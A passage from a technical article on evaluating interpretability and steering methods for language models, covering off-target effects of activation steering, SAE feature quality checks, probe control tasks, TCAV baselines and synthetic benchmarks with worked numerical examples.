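| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
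| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Again, methods that detected a concept well often steered the model poorly. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. Linear probes were among the best detectors and had the lowest steering score in the table.

An average of 0.165 is hard to interpret on its own. It could mean that one answer in 12 was perfect and the rest got 0. Those zeros could come from steering that was too weak or that ruined the answer, and the three separate ratings would show which problem occurred.

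Better feature selection has since brought SAEs up to LoRA's level in some cases, but not up to the level of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen, who achieved some of those results, also questioned the language model's ratings. They found that it gave a concept rating of 0 to some steered texts that were on the intended topic or close to it. In a small trial, students rated some texts higher than the language model did, but there was no clear sign that the model favoured one steering method over another.

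The instruction rating also measures only whether an answer relates to the request, so a fluent recipe that gives a dangerously short cooking time for chicken could get full marks.

### Why a single strength isn't enough

In AxBench, the instruction rating fell as strength increased for every method. The concept rating generally kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. Each setting is one point on a trade-off, so comparing two methods at one setting each can be misleading.

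Suppose method A gets a concept rating of 1.0 and an instruction rating of 1.6, while method B gets 1.4 and 1.2, so neither is better on both. If a stronger setting raises A's concept rating to 1.6 and lowers its instruction rating to 1.2, A is better than B at that instruction rating. The full curves would show this, and whether B is better at other instruction ratings. As with image edits, a fair comparison needs either equal intended effects or equal side effects.

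A method can also look safe because it barely steers the model. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on Gemma 2 9B. Simply adding a direction to the activations achieved its goal 30–40% of the time and reduced performance on other tasks by 10–20%. Angular Steering, which rotates the activations instead, preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time.

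Steering more features is another way to steer more strongly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* varied the number of steered features from 100 to 1,500. Success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. The paper also reports n-gram fluency, a score that drops when text becomes repetitive. When steering the sentiment of Llama 2 7B, one way of choosing features raised success from 38% to 60% but lowered fluency from 4.43 to 3.98. Another did better than the first on both measures, with 66% success and a fluency of 4.26.

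### Unexpected changes in bias and safety studies

Steering changed Claude 3 Sonnet's answers on subjects that seemed unrelated to the feature, even within the range where the model kept its general knowledge. Anthropic tested a feature that was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. A feature for considering multiple perspectives unexpectedly reduced several kinds of bias without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

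The study covered only 29 of millions of features, and its estimates were noisy because the researchers sampled ten answers per question. Prompting seemed to have off-target effects of a similar size in a preliminary comparison, so the problem may not be specific to feature steering.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, examined more kinds of behaviour. They steered three models to refuse less, to invent fewer facts or to show less bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets. If y is the score on a dataset before steering and y' the score after it,

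effectiveness = average of (y' − y) / (1 − y) on the target's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y' − y)²) on all the other datasets

Raising a target score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.5. If four other scores change by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, their average change is zero, but entanglement, the root mean square of the changes, is 0.07. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also counts an unintended improvement the same as an equal loss.

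Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a reasoning test alone would have missed nearly all of the side effects. Social behaviours, such as agreeing uncritically with the user, changed much more, and some scores fell by as much as 76%. Steering against invented facts moved political answers to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering became more effective for two of the three goals, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that resemble the target cases, kept most of the benefit with less entanglement. It worked poorly for bias because it often acted on ordinary prompts that looked too similar to the target ones.

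In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that steering a model towards unrelated behaviours could weaken its safety behaviour, and that removing one learned component from the steering vector largely restored it.

### Forecasting effects on 67 behaviours

One way to catch unexpected side effects is to measure many more behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67, from conciseness to explaining code, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They could reliably steer 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model. For each one, they found the range of steering strengths that did not make the text degenerate, generated answers at five strengths within it, and had another language model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

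Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Many of the effects were part of a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix.

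The effect of steering towards one behaviour on another often differed from the reverse effect. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity of two steering directions can't predict this difference because it is the same in both orders. It explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours not used in the fitting, and the best of five variants explained 23%.

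The researchers' own forecast uses different directions for writing and reading:

predicted effect of behaviour A on behaviour B = r_B · (W v_A)

Here v_A is the steering direction for A, r_B is a probe for B at a later layer, and W is a linear map that predicts the later layer's activations from the earlier one's. Both W and the probes are fitted on ordinary text without steering. Suppose W is the identity, v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Steering A then raises B by 0.5, but steering B lowers A by 0.5. The two steering directions are perpendicular, so a cosine check would predict no effect in either direction.

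The strongest tenth of the forecast's predictions had the correct sign 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its ranking of side effects was less accurate, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects. How easily steering disturbs each behaviour in general was a better predictor of which effects would be large than the forecast was.

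These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. They also depend on the model that scored the answers. A second model agreed with it closely, but blind human ratings matched its ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

### Stability and collateral spread

SAE features can replace a hand-written concept list. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added one feature's direction to the activations and measured how the output and later features changed, without interpreting any of the features.

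For each context i, let Δᵢ be the list of changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, and let Δ̄ be the average of these lists. Then

stability = average over contexts of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

A stability of 1 means that the effects all lie along one line. A signed version leaves out the absolute value, so it also penalises a feature whose effect reverses in some contexts. The other measure is

collateral spread = average number of later features that move by more than 0.05 / average length of Δᵢ

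If one feature moves 40 later features and changes the output by 10 units, its collateral spread is 40/10, or 4. A second feature that moves 20 later features but changes the output by only 4 units has a spread of 20/4, or 5. The second feature disturbs fewer features in total but more per unit of output change.

Stability is similar to Hoang and colleagues' agreement score, but it compares each effect with the average effect instead of with the other effects, which gives higher numbers. If all effects are equally large and there are many contexts, a stability of 0.22 means the average cosine similarity between the effects in two contexts is at most about 0.05.

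Duan steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and tried to predict the results from measurements made beforehand. These included how often a feature is active alongside others, how closely its direction resembles those of other features, and how strongly that direction affects token scores. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for features held out of the fitting. It also compares features predicted to steer cleanly with those predicted to steer messily, using new texts.

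| Model | Predicting signed stability | Predicting number of features moved | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The predictions helped to select cleaner features, but the results varied by model. Only GPT-2 improved significantly on both measures. Pythia improved on stability, and Llama on collateral spread. In Gemma, the unsigned version of stability was essentially unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.03. The selected features had a collateral spread only 4% lower than the others, and a slight difference in the size of their effects may explain part of that. The most informative measurement also varied between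 models, so a researcher would have to refit the predictor for each one.

Duan also steered very weakly, adding one unit of each feature's direction in the main experiments. Duan tried other strengths only in GPT-2, where the advantage in collateral spread was smaller at a strength of 2. Earlier experiments on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B used strengths above 100, so Duan's figures for that model may not apply to steering strong enough to change its output.

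Collateral spread covers only later features that are often active, so it can miss a rare but important one. It counts a feature that moves by 0.06 the same as one that moves by 6. It also counts changes that ought to happen. For example, steering towards the passive voice should affect features that prepare the word "by".

### Which features change in the steered text

Those earlier experiments come from Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They measured side effects in the finished text instead of in the activations during steering. For each of 16,384 SAE features, they generated 896 short texts while steering with it. They then ran the texts back through the model and computed

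effect = average feature activations on steered text − average feature activations on unsteered text

The result is a list with one entry for every SAE feature. One feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model output years, and the list showed increases in features for the digits of a year.

The largest increase, 4.6, was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. The next largest was 1.4. A list of every feature's change can therefore leave the largest one unexplained, and it omits any change that the SAE has no feature for.

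The researchers used these measurements to design better steering vectors, a method they called SAE-Targeted Steering. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects y of any vector x:

y = xM + b

The column Mⱼ is the direction that most increases feature j, and b contains changes that the formula predicts for every vector. The new steering vector is

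s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to length one. The first term promotes the target, and the second counteracts the changes that steering tends to cause regardless of its target.

The researchers had GPT-4o mini rate texts for the intended topic and for coherence, then multiplied the two ratings and plotted the product over a range of steering strengths. At its best strength, the new method beat difference of means and ordinary SAE features on seven of nine topics. For London, it scored 0.58 and the other two scored about 0.01, because their texts hardly mentioned London at any strength. For French, difference of means was slightly better.

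At very high strengths, nearly all the London texts were about fashion shows and art exhibitions. Rating texts one at a time can't reveal this kind of side effect, because each text may be coherent and on topic.

### Steering with less damage

Nguyen and colleagues define damage without needing either concept names or an SAE. If steering changes the activations from h to h', and f is any meaningful direction other than the target,

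collateral damage = average over f of (f·(h' − h))²

Nobody can list every such f, so the average is estimated from activations on ordinary text. This estimate gives more weight to directions that the model uses heavily. Suppose the average squared activation is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, and the two activations vary independently around zero. Moving 0.5 along the first axis causes damage of 4 × 0.5² = 1, while moving the same distance along the second causes about 0.06.

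COAST looks for the activations that cause the least damage among those with the original length and the required similarity to the target direction. At the same rate of steering success, the model's accuracy on other tasks was up to 20% higher with COAST than with simple addition.

On six benchmarks with Qwen 2.5 14B, the damage score correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9. This makes it a useful warning sign, but stronger steering generally raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so many measures of how far the activations moved might show a similar correlation. A more demanding test would compare edits that move the activations equally far. The score also counts any movement along a heavily used direction as damage. Making a model answer in French, for example, has to change much of what it normally does in English, and the score can't distinguish those necessary changes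 from harmful ones.

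## How do we know that a score reflects the model and not the test?

A feature can score well for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents the concept. The probe may have memorised the labels, a random direction might score just as well, or the classifier that measures side effects may confuse two concepts. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests can't detect these problems because they measure only whether a score falls when the label is wrong, so each problem needs its own control.

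### Did the probe learn the concept itself?

A probe learns from labels, so it may do some of the work that a researcher credits to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. The language model never learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The comparison gives

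probe selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe is almost as accurate on the real tags as the large neural network, which scores 97.3%. But the network also learned nearly all the arbitrary tags, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but doesn't prove that it did. Cutting the network to ten hidden units made it much more selective and hardly changed its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably increase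 selectivity.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

That explanation also shows a weakness of the method, which is that accuracy on the control task depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through a prompt learned 74% of the control tags. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the activations. The description is longer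 when the probe has to memorise a lot, and the paper reports that its probes don't need the tuning that control tasks require.

A control must preserve any shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

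These studies checked probes but not searches through SAE features or steering scores. Computing F1 for a single feature involves no training, but choosing the best of 65,000 features uses the labels. By the earlier estimate for chance matches, the best of that many random features would reach a correlation of about 0.24 on 400 inputs. A fair control repeats the whole search with shuffled labels.

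### Would any direction do as well?

Image researchers met a similar problem when they used directions to explain a classifier's decisions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know, for example, whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. Their method is called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV):

1. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector.
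2. For each zebra image, compute the gradient g, which lists how fast the zebra logit rises as each activation rises. The sensitivity to stripes is g·v.
3. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

If g = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so this image counts towards the score. If 90 of 100 zebra images have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9.

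A high score can be meaningless, because even a random set of images gives a vector. If every zebra image had the same gradient, for example, almost any direction would score exactly 0 or 1, and a random direction would score 1 half the time.

Kim and colleagues retrained the vector about 500 times, each time with different random images, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored highly for zebras but failed this test. Of the concepts that passed in that layer, "striped" was the most important.

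The test is lenient, though. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.013, so an average of 0.54 passes easily. The runs also share the same concept images, so they are more alike than independent samples. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. It recommends a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels hundreds of times to see what scores arise by chance. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set of images from another.

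More data doesn't fix the problem for concepts with almost no influence. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that these concepts' sensitivities lie near zero, where a tiny change in the concept vector can turn a positive vote into a negative one. It replaces each vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. With α = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0, while a sensitivity of 0.3 still counts as almost 1.

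A random direction may be too weak a baseline for SAE features. Removing a feature that is active on half of all inputs will usually harm the model's performance more than removing a rare one, regardless of what the features represent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) therefore compares each candidate with features that are active about equally often. Some of the steering results described earlier have passed the simpler comparison with random directions. In Ong and colleagues' study of 67 behaviours, for instance, random directions had almost no effect.

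### Would an untrained network score as well?

Text has a lot of structure before any model processes it. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word representations through an untrained network and still got 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, only 0.9 percentage points below ELMo's first layer. The gap in selectivity was wider, with 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 for ELMo's first layer.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made randomised copies by replacing the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. Some copies kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. They trained SAEs on all versions and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features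 from each SAE and score the descriptions.

In the largest model, fuzzing results for trained and randomised networks overlapped. Detection and reconstruction scores were also often similar. As a stricter control, the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. Fuzzing scores then fell to near chance.

The high scores for random networks may be correct. A random network still responds consistently to "Tuesday", so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and "the word Tuesday" is a correct description of it. To look for such single-word features, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on one token scores 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens scores 3 bits. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the randomised models, so the randomised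 models' features mostly tracked one token or a few.

A good description score is therefore evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that the model learned anything to produce that feature. A concept that depends on context, such as sarcasm, would be a better test than a single word. The result has exceptions. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess in which trained models clearly beat random ones.

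An untrained model is a better control for tests of reading than for tests of steering. An untrained language model produces nonsense whether or not anyone steers it, so comparing its fluency or instruction ratings would be uninformative.

### Would random features score as well?

Another control keeps the trained model but makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions. One froze the directions that the features write along at random values. Another froze the weights that the features read with, also at random values. A milder one let the writing directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting point at 0.8 or more.

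| Test | Normal SAE | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random reading weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detection scoring | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row comes from one SAE design and the others from another, and sparsity also varies between rows. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

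In one-feature probing, guessing scores 0.5, and features with random reading weights achieved three quarters of the normal SAE's gain over that baseline. The researchers think this is because the SAE has so many features that some will match a concept by chance. The perfect tie in the next column is less surprising, because a probe uses only the features' activations, not their writing directions.

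RAVEL did better than the headline result suggests. An intervention that does nothing scores about 0.5, and the two fully random versions achieved only a third to three fifths of the normal SAE's gain over that baseline. Only the mildly restricted SAE matched the normal one, and its directions weren't very random. A typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given concept direction, but the mildly restricted SAE's limit of 0.8 lets training raise that to about 0.6.

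Normal SAEs also vary between training runs. Chanin cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs shared only about 30% of their features when they were identical except for their random starting values. A feature that appears in one run may therefore reflect that run as much as the model.

### What if the correct answer is known?

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against. Researchers can instead build artificial data from features they know. A program chooses a set of directions, decides which ones are present in each example and how strongly, and adds them up. The SAE receives only the sum, and the researchers compare the features it finds with the ones used to build the data.

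*SynthSAEBench* plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Two thirds of the features form hierarchies, so that a narrow feature can appear only with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Some features are correlated, and some are much more common than others. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on the true labels reached 0.97. Even that F1 overstates the SAE's performance, because it averages over the SAE's 4,096 features and leaves out the planted features that have no match, of which there are at least 12,288.

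SAEs that reconstructed the data well didn't always recover the planted features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed the data best but matched the planted features poorly. Korznikov and colleagues found a more extreme case with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so the result depends heavily on the SAE and on what the researchers plant. Their data were also more crowded, since two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.10 in 100 dimensions but only 0.04 in 768.

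Planted features can test both SAEs and the scores used to rate them. In Chanin's audit, described earlier, sparse probing tracked SAE quality reasonably well, while Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and spurious-correlation removal did not. Using 16 features instead of one made the probe a worse guide for single planted features, but raised its rank correlation with SAE quality from 0.48 to 0.87 for combinations such as "capital L or lowercase l".

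Chanin also tested planted features that were so rare that the SAE was unlikely to learn them. A sound score shouldn't correlate with SAE quality on these features. Sparse probing with one feature had a correlation of 0.01. TPP had a correlation of 0.42, although it had shown no correlation on the features that the SAE was meant to learn. Automated descriptions and RAVEL can't be tested this way, because planted features have no names to describe and involve no language model whose answers could change.

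A direction can match a planted feature perfectly and still fail to detect it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) planted 32 features in eight dimensions and counted a match when the cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, was at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched features were never active when the planted feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 were never active. This happens partly because small networks often store two features in opposite directions. Since the match ignores sign, an SAE feature for one also counts as a match for the other, even though it is never active when the other is present. Steering with the correct sign still works, so an SAE feature can be used to produce a concept that it can't detect. Bal repeated the audit on an SAE for GPT-2 with 83 concepts, but only seven had a match, and one of those matches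 was inactive.

*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns known from real models, including the good probing results of Matryoshka SAEs despite their weaker reconstruction, and the gap between SAEs and ordinary probes. But it assumes that every concept is a straight direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin found that the correlation between spurious-correlation removal and SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable choices for the artificial data. Artificial data are therefore most useful for finding faults. An SAE that fails on data that fit its own assumptions is unlikely to succeed in a real model, but one that succeeds on them may still fail in a real model.

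To test TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four image classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy. If a classifier was still accurate, it had been relying on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched the results of this check. People who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels, correctly judged whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

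### Does the measuring classifier mix up two concepts?

Every measure of off-target effects depends on the classifiers that detect them. Suppose a classifier for lipstick has learned from photographs in which nearly everybody wearing lipstick is a woman. Its logits might average as follows on test images that include all four combinations equally often:

| | Lipstick | No lipstick |
|---|---|---|
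| Women | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Men | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Adding lipstick raises the lipstick classifier's logit by 3, and changing a man into a woman raises it by 2. An edit that changes only gender would therefore seem to add lipstick, with two thirds of the full effect. The same fault can hide a real change in lipstick. If an edit changes a man into a woman and removes enough lipstick to lower the logit by 2, the two changes cancel and the logit stays the same.

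The remedy is to test each classifier on the other concepts. Mueller and colleagues did this in their four-concept study and found that each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the rest. But a leak may not show up in accuracy alone. If the logits in the example vary little within each group, the classifier predicts "lipstick" whenever the logit is positive, so it is always right about lipstick and no better than chance at gender. Yet a random woman has a higher logit than a random man 75% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.75, while a classifier without the leak would have an AUC of 0.5. Steering selectivity uses log-odds, and image metrics such as Attribute Dependency use logits, so the check should use logits too.

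A researcher who knows how much a change in one concept moves another concept's classifier can correct for it. Suppose that changing a man to a woman, with lipstick unchanged, raises the gender classifier's logit by 4 and the lipstick classifier's logit by 2, and that the gender classifier ignores lipstick. If an edit raises the gender logit by 4 but leaves the lipstick logit unchanged, a loss of lipstick must have lowered the lipstick logit by 2, cancelling the effect of gender. With more concepts, the same calculation uses a matrix of every classifier's response to every concept. It assumes that the effects add up, and it needs test images of rare combinations such as men wearing lipstick.

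### Would another test set give a different answer?

A feature can seem to mean different things on different data. If a feature is active on all text in Romance languages and no other text, the label "French" has a perfect F1 on a test set of English and French. On 1,000 texts that include 100 each in French, Spanish and Italian, the label's precision falls to one third and its F1 to 0.5. As with grey hair and wrinkles earlier, the first test set could not distinguish "French" from "Romance language", because French was the only Romance language in it.

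Even when the label is right, precision and F1 depend on how common the concept is. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of inputs with the concept and 1% of inputs without it. If half the inputs contain the concept, precision is 0.99 and F1 is 0.94. If one in 100 does, precision is 0.48 and F1 is 0.62, though the feature behaves the same way. Recall and AUC don't change. Jørgensen and Hansen's calibrated F1 was designed to remove this dependence.

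Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a description on different data from those used to write it, because it may fit only accidental features of the original examples. Using several unrelated datasets is a stricter test, because a label such as "French" is less likely to fit all of them by accident.

Using many datasets also makes comparisons between SAEs more reliable. Chanin trained four slight variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each to see which was best. In one-feature probing on the original five datasets, a different variant scored best in each round of training. The newer set of 113 datasets revealed small but real differences between the variants, as did RAVEL's average score and the measures of reconstruction. The other scores, including those for automated descriptions, mostly reflected chance differences between training runs.
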